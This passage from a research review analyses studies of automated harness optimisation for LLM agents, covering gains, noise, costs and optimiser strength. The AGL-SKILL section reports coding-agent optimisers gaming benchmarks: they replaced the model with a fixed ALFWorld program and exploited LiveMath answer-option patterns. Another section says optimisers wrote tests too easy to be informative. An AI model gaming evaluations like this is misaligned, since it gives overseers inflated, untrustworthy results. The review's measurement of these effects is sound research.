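This is a serious challenge to the 7.3-point gain in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, but the experiments differed. Wang and colleagues used half as many rounds, made one attempt per task in each round, and switched off a component that looks up existing agent designs. Their GPT-5.4 agent started at about 76%, compared with 69.7% for Lin and colleagues. With only 34 test tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement of a few points.

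AutoSaddler found a ten-point gain on its own Terminal-Bench split (four more solved tasks out of 40), whereas the other study found almost no change over 34 tasks. The two studies used different optimisers and starting harnesses, and both tests are small enough that the results are compatible with a modest true gain in each.

Retries and harness edits can also differ in running cost, even when their search budgets are equal. Making five attempts at each task costs about five times as much as making one, for as long as the agent is in use. A better harness only has to be found once, and may then cost no more to run. Retries are the better choice for a fixed set of tasks, but a harness edit can be better over thousands of new ones if it works on tasks the optimiser has not seen.

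### Unfamiliar games

The same study also found clear gains when it started from well-engineered harnesses on two sets of long games. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent must discover the rules and goals of a visual game by playing it, and the score compares the number of actions it needs with a human baseline. Wang and colleagues started from VISTA, a strong published harness for these games, with its memory updates switched off. They let the agent rewrite its own memory, skills, tools and control code while it played, and compared it with an agent that had the same number of actions but a fixed harness.

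Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 with the changing harness and 43.3 with the fixed one, while GPT-5.6 Terra scored 38.2 with the changing harness and 21.1 with the fixed one. Part of this gain only restores what the published version of VISTA already did. With its memory updates, that version scored 59.3 with Opus and 25.9 with Terra, so the gains over it are 18.2 and 12.3 points. The agents wrote tools for comparing successive frames and marking routes, and Terra's score on one game rose from 11.8 to 100. Opus's score rose on 19 of the 25 games and fell on four.

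Claude Code and Codex, which their developers had designed for their own models, were the starting harnesses on five games and simulators from EdgeBench, including the dungeon game NetHack. Editing the harness during a 12-hour session raised the average best score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. These are averages over two runs.

Wang and colleagues suggest that Terminal-Bench leaves little for a harness to add, because a shell and a short prompt are enough for most of the tasks a model can solve. The games, by contrast, are unfamiliar, reward special tools and give detailed feedback. So even a polished general-purpose harness may have a lot of room to improve on a task its designers did not prepare for. But the harness edits are specific to each game, and the results don't show that a harness from one game would help with another. VISTA's developers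 report that, with the stronger Claude Opus 5, it gets perfect scores on all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, which leaves no room for improvement there.

### Repeating the optimisation

A second optimisation run may produce different edits and a different gain. *AT-AT* (2026), which describes an optimiser for agents' tools, distinguishes this optimiser noise from evaluation noise, the variation between tests of the same harness. Repeating the tests reduces only evaluation noise. An experimenter has to repeat the whole process from the starting harness to measure both.

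Park and colleagues ran the optimisation three times on GAIA2. Their main run raised the score from 53.0% to 62.0%, a gain of 9.0 points, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points across three test passes. An independent run reached 58.6%, a gain of 5.6 points, and a further run, with training tasks from a different simulated user's phone, gained 5.9. All three gains are worthwhile, but the published headline is the largest. The first two runs differ by 3.4 points, almost three times the standard deviation between passes, which suggests that repeated tests of one harness understate how much results vary between optimisation runs.

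*AGL-SKILL* (2026) also attributes most of the difference between coding agents used as optimisers to variation between runs. On every benchmark in the paper, the difference between Codex and Copilot, both running GPT-5.6 Sol, was no larger than the difference between repeated runs of the same optimiser. A single run that improves a strong agent by two or three points therefore shows that the optimiser can achieve such a gain, but not that a developer should expect it.

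### The price of a few points

A full pass in the Terminus-KIRA runs cost $180, or about $2 per task attempt. The best run used 129 attempts, which would cost about $260 at that rate, and the optimiser's own model added very little to the cost. The search was cheap because it was short. By comparison, Meta-Harness typically evaluates about 60 harnesses in a run, which would cost almost $11,000 if each evaluation were a full pass at the same price.

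Confirming a small gain can cost more than finding it. The average gain in the three runs was 3.4 points, and about 18% of the tasks changed outcome. If those changes were mostly chance, a developer would need about 14 passes, seven with each version, for a gain of that size to be two standard errors above zero. At $180 a pass, they would cost about $2,500, roughly ten times as much as the best run's search, and would confirm the gain only on those 89 tasks.

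Whether the gain is worth the money depends mainly on how often the agent will run. Let C be the cost of finding and confirming the new harness, N the number of tasks the agent will handle before someone replaces it, d the lift as a fraction, v the value of one more solved task, and k the extra running cost per task. The net benefit is

N × (d × v − k) − C.

If C is $2,800, the lift is 3.4 points and there is no extra running cost, the developer breaks even after about 16,500 tasks when each additional success is worth $5, or after about 1,650 when it is worth $50. If the new harness costs 20 cents more per task, the developer never breaks even at $5 per success. Shorter prompts and fewer wasted calls can make k negative, and the edit may then be worth having even without a higher score.

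Retries, by contrast, add a cost to every task. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, choosing among five attempts without tests gained about four points over one attempt. At $2 per attempt, the four extra attempts would cost $8 per task, so each additional success would cost about $200. A developer with a few valuable tasks may prefer retries to searching for a better harness. Another option is to let the model reason for longer. On AppWorld, Kim and colleagues found that two harnesses they had optimised at medium reasoning effort still scored slightly below the high-effort reference, both on single attempts and over 128 attempts.

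## Would a better optimiser or a larger budget recover the missing gains?

A small gain can mean that the agent has little headroom or that the optimiser is weak. An experimenter can test this by keeping the agent fixed and giving the optimiser more evaluations, a stronger model or better instructions. If the gain rises, the first result understated the headroom. If none of these changes helps, a lack of headroom becomes more likely. Most such experiments start from weak harnesses, so they are only indirect evidence about why the gains from strong harnesses are small.

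### More evaluations

For *VeRO*, Ursekar and colleagues gave the same optimiser, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, budgets of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 evaluations, with three runs for each budget and task:

| Benchmark | Held-out score as the budget rose from 2 to 32 evaluations |
|---|---|
| GAIA | 0.119 at 2, 0.195 at 8, level until 16, then 0.170 at 32 |
| TAU-Bench Retail | rose at every step, from 0.412 to 0.528 |
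| GPQA | stayed between 0.600 and 0.630 |
| MATH | stayed between 0.890 and 0.897 |

The flat scores on GPQA and MATH are consistent with the target model's ability limiting performance. Ursekar and colleagues suggest that Retail kept improving because its agent has many tools for the optimiser to refine, and that on GAIA the optimiser increasingly made unreliable prompt edits in longer runs.

The decline on GAIA is only about two questions out of 87. In the main *VeRO* experiment, the same optimiser averaged 0.26 over three runs with eight evaluations, which differs from its three-run average with the same budget in the budget experiment by more than the decline. Part of that difference may come from scoring, because Ursekar and colleagues ran the chosen version again in the budget experiment, which removes some of the luck in its selection.

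The rise on Retail is more convincing. If budget made no difference, five scores would rise at every step only once in 120 times. But the size of the effect is uncertain, because the same optimiser averaged 0.55 with eight evaluations in the main experiment, slightly more than it reached here with 32.

Other experiments also found little benefit from spending more. In *AGL-SKILL*, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol optimised agents for five benchmarks with budgets of $5, $10 or $25, which covered both the optimiser's own calls and the test runs of the target agent. *AGL-SKILL* reports that the $25 runs scored only three points higher than the $5 runs on average, and that a quarter of the $25 runs stopped with more than a fifth of the budget unspent. By a new calculation from the published scores, the extra money added 8.7 points on LiveMath, a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, and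 an average of 1.4 points on the other four benchmarks.

*HarnessOpt-Bench* didn't limit how many of their own tokens the optimisers could use. Across runs of the same optimiser on the same task, using twice as many tokens was associated with a change in normalised gain of −0.005 (95% interval −0.055 to +0.029). The optimisers chose how many tokens to use, so this doesn't show what would happen if someone made them think for longer. Evaluations were more of a constraint, as the median optimiser used 83% of the test cases it could run, and 101 of 180 runs exhausted the allowance on at least one set of tasks.

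The right stopping point can also differ between target models. In *Reinforcement Building*, the optimiser, Claude Opus 5.5, proposed edits in rounds, and the system accepted an edit only if it raised the agent's score on 40 separate security tasks and did so again in fresh runs. With Gemma-4-31B as the target model, the system accepted edits in rounds 1 and 4 and rejected all later ones. With the smaller Gemma-4-E4B, it accepted edits in rounds 3, 7 and 11, and the last two added 13 and 12 points on those tasks. Stopping after four rounds would have missed those two large improvements without losing any of the edits accepted for Gemma-4-31B.

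### A stronger model in the optimiser

The choice of model made a large difference in the main *HarnessOpt-Bench* experiment. Ursekar and colleagues ranked five models on each of four tasks in two shared coding harnesses, then averaged the ranks. The gains below are new averages over all three coding harnesses that each model used:

| Optimiser's model | Average rank | OfficeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | Terminal-Bench | GAIA |
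|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.12 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.75 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.12 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.12 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4.88 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

Opus ranked clearly above the other four and Terra clearly below the rest, but the middle three were too close to rank. On OfficeQA, Opus closed more than twice as much of the gap to a perfect score as Terra did. Someone who had tried only Terra would have badly underestimated how much improvement was possible.

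These starting harnesses were weak, however, and the results from stronger ones are mixed. On GAIA, the average optimiser barely improved the functional agent, but Opus added about 2, 6 and 8 points in its three coding harnesses. Weak optimisers therefore seem to explain much of the missing gain there. On Terminal-Bench, no configuration added more than about three points to the OpenCode agent. That agent may have had little room to improve, or improving it may have been too hard for all five models.

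Ursekar and colleagues also tested whether newer models are better optimisers. They ran five successive models from each of two families, Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 and GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol, released between November 2025 and July 2026. The newest model gained clearly more than the oldest in all six comparisons. The rank correlation between release order and gain was between 0.90 and 1.00. With five models, 0.90 means one neighbouring pair was out of order.

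This series used only weak starting points, the crude OfficeQA harness and the GAIA stub. It shows that newer models are better at building an agent and at fixing a crude one, but not that they gain more when they start from a strong harness. Sol gained less from the functional agent than from the GAIA stub, which is a reason not to assume that they do.

The result also seems to conflict with *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, where the choice of optimiser made little difference, probably because those optimisers could not rewrite the agent's code, while the ones in *HarnessOpt-Bench* could. In *VeRO*, too, GEPA and the restricted version of the optimiser both averaged 0.54 over the five tasks, while the default version, which could edit all the code, averaged 0.61.

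The optimiser's own harness matters less consistently. In *VeRO*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.53 in plain Claude Code, 0.55 with *VeRO*'s tools added, and 0.61 in the coding agent that Ursekar and colleagues built for the purpose. But in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, the developers' own coding tools had no general advantage. They beat OpenCode in 10 of 20 comparisons and mini-swe-agent in only 6 of 20.

### What optimisers edit and read

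An optimiser may also miss improvements because it keeps trying the same kind of edit. Ursekar and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to label the edits that *VeRO*'s optimiser made between evaluations by type, such as changes to prompts, tools or workflow. After the first round of edits, the optimiser changed prompts more than half the time. It worked on tools more often for GAIA, where the agent started with none.

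They measured variety with entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of edits of type i. An even split between four types gives 2 bits. If 70% of the edits are to prompts and 10% are of each other type, entropy falls to about 1.36 bits. In the *VeRO* runs, it dropped sharply after the first round. Ursekar and colleagues think optimisers often go back to prompts when more ambitious edits fail. But an optimiser that builds the necessary tools first and then adjusts the instructions would produce the same pattern, and that may be a sensible way to work.

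For *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar and colleagues counted how many of eight parts of the harness each optimiser edited: the prompt, context management, step limit, retries and timeouts, tool definitions, answer extraction, retrieval and reasoning effort. They compared this and other habits with normalised gain:

| Habit | Rank correlation with gain, range over four tasks |
|---|---|
| Share of the eight parts edited | +0.40 to +0.80 |
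| Number of lines changed | +0.50 to +0.88 |
| Share of actions spent reading evaluation output | −0.42 to −0.75 |

None of this shows that telling an optimiser to edit more and read less would help. Each data point is the average for one combination of model and coding harness, and the 15 combinations come from only five models. On OfficeQA, Opus edited all eight parts in every run, while Terra edited about half, but Opus may have gained more because it wrote better code rather than because it edited more parts. Success can also lead to more editing, since an optimiser with a working idea can build on it, while one that is stuck may spend more time reading results.

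The results for a single model don't always follow the overall pattern. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5.6 Sol edited 12% of the parts and gained 0.38 when it worked in mini-swe-agent, but edited 67% and gained only 0.11 when it worked in Codex. The optimisers requested full traces in only 7 of the 180 runs, and in most runs they relied on short summaries of each case. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether studying the traces carefully would help.

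Better optimisers also tended to produce agents that used more tokens. On OfficeQA, the harnesses that Opus submitted used between 1.1 and 2.6 million tokens per attempt, compared with about half a million for Terra's. In one run, Opus had the agent research each question three times in parallel and merge the answers, then tried raising the number to four, five and six. Gain and token use rose together on three of the four tasks. Some of the gain that a stronger optimiser recovers therefore comes from extra computation, which the developer pays for on every task.

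### More guidance for the optimiser

Instructions are easier to test than habits, because the experimenter chooses them. To explain why Pawn did best with the detailed Cookbook+Reasoning template and Knight with the short Minimal one, Ursekar and colleagues suggest that detailed guidance helps an optimiser add structure to a bare agent but constrains it when the agent is already capable. These are the published means and standard deviations on FACTS Search:

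| Template | Pawn | Knight |
|---|---|---|
| Cookbook+Reasoning | 57.9% ± 6.8 | 66.6% ± 2.1 |
| Minimal | 53.7% ± 5.2 | 68.7% ± 1.5 |
| Tool-Centric | 55.8% ± 0.9 | 68.0% ± 1.6 |
| Evidence-Based | 53.3% ± 1.1 | 66.6% ± 0.9 |

Each figure comes from four runs, or three for Knight with Minimal, which is too few to support the conclusion that the two agents need different instructions. Pawn scored 4.2 points higher with Cookbook+Reasoning than with Minimal, with a standard error of about 4.4 points. Knight scored 2.1 points higher with Minimal, with a standard error of about 1.3. The differences point in opposite directions, as they should if the conclusion is right, but the gap between them is only about 1.4 standard errors from zero.

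The GAIA scores add little support, because Knight's total gain over four runs was only one answer higher with Minimal than with Cookbook+Reasoning. If all four templates were equally good, the two agents would still have different best templates three times out of four by chance.

Ursekar and colleagues also conclude that the templates with the highest peaks are the least predictable. Pawn's results on FACTS Search did vary far more with Cookbook+Reasoning and Minimal than with the other two templates, but on GAIA they varied least with Cookbook+Reasoning. Speed differed more clearly, with agents from the Evidence-Based runs taking less than half as long per question as those from the Tool-Centric runs, probably because the Evidence-Based template discourages complicated new tools.

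*AGL-SKILL* also tested several kinds of guidance and found that none consistently helped. Some optimisers received only a short description of the task, while others also had a written guide to optimisation, explaining how to track the budget, what kinds of change to consider and how to read failures. Three further versions told the optimiser to raise the score first and cut costs later, to split the work between two subagents, or to compare several candidates in separate copies of the code. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the unguided optimisers reached 74.1%, those with the guide 72.7%, and the other three versions between 68.0% and 73.6%.

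The unguided agents also scored higher than every published skill-optimisation method in the comparison. SkillOpt, which improves a single document of instructions, had the best published score on all five benchmarks, tied with another method on LiveMath:

| Benchmark | Unguided coding agents | SkillOpt |
|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench (editing workbooks) | 27.7 → 69.4 | 36.1 → 47.5 |
| OfficeQA | 32.2 → 53.9 | 22.1 → 48.8 |
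| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game) | 57.8 → 99.8 | 73.1 → 85.8 |
| SearchQA (questions with web snippets) | 76.4 → 82.4 | 75.9 → 80.2 |
| LiveMath | 26.1 → 64.9 | 14.7 → 32.8 |

The coding agents could change much more than a document, including the target agent's code and tools, which gave them more room to find gains. In almost every ALFWorld run, the coding agent replaced the model with a fixed program that plays the game, so the finished agent made no model calls. In most LiveMath runs, it found patterns in the answer options that let the target agent answer some questions without reading the mathematics. A larger budget helped most on LiveMath, so part of the gain from spending more came from better use of this shortcut.

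On the other three benchmarks, the advantage is large for spreadsheets and small for the rest. On OfficeQA, SkillOpt gained more points, 26.7 against 21.7, from a lower starting score. *AGL-SKILL* takes the SkillOpt figures from the SkillOpt developers' report, so differences in setup may also affect the comparison.

Weaker optimisers may still need a fixed procedure. *AGL-SKILL* cites an experiment by Xue and Yang in which a frontier model that designed its own optimisation process matched or beat SkillOpt and GEPA, but a mid-strength model did not.

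### The newest optimisers

The optimisers in *VeRO* and *HarnessOpt-Bench* are no longer the strongest available. *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models six hours to build a coding harness from scratch, using only Python's standard library. It tested each harness with three models on three tasks that involve writing fast GPU code and two that involve fixing bugs. The harness built by Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.468, compared with 0.322 for Opus 5's and 0.309 for GPT-6.1 Sol's. Claude Code, a mature harness used as the human baseline, scored 0.438.

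Opus 5.5's lead over Claude Code depends on one bug fix. Its harness fixed three bugs in six attempts, while Claude Code fixed two and did better on the other tasks. With one fewer fix, Opus 5.5 would have scored about 0.40. Opus 5.5 also spent about four times as much as Opus 5 on model calls. Still, a harness that took six hours to write performed about as well as a mature product. This suggests that Opus 5.5 can supply much of what a strong harness needs, but Zhou and colleagues did not have it improve one.

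*Reinforcement Building* also used Opus 5.5, and its SEC-bench score rose from 45.5% to 77.7% with Gemma-4-31B and from 59.5% to 91.8% with GPT-OSS-120B. The starting harness was again basic, with one agent, a shell and a set of instructions. Part of the GPT-OSS gain came from a tool for applying code changes, which the optimiser added because the agent kept corrupting files with its text-editing commands. A mature coding harness would probably already have such a tool.

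### When the optimiser writes its own tests

In most of these experiments, the benchmark supplies the tests. A developer with a new product often has none, so the optimiser must write them. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) asked models to interview a simulated client and then build agents for seven business tasks. In one version, the model also had to write its own tests and use them to improve the agent before submitting it.

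This extra stage had no consistent benefit. Srivastava and colleagues built each agent three times and, for each held-out test, counted only the lowest of the three scores. In the benchmark's own coding harness, Claude Opus 5 scored 44.7% with the optimisation stage and 55.7% without it, but almost all of that difference came from one task, reviewing invoices. In Claude Code, it scored 59.1% with the stage and 51.7% without.

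The tests the optimiser wrote were often too easy. They had a median of 7.5 examples, and in 86 of 132 builds the agent reached a near-perfect score on them, after two or three rounds on average. In the 13 Claude Opus 4.8 builds that Srivastava and colleagues examined more closely, the agent's score rose by an average of 16.9 points on the model's own tests but only 3.2 on the held-out ones. In 26 of the 132 builds, the agent scored at least 99% on the first evaluation, so a larger budget would not have helped unless the optimiser first wrote harder tests.
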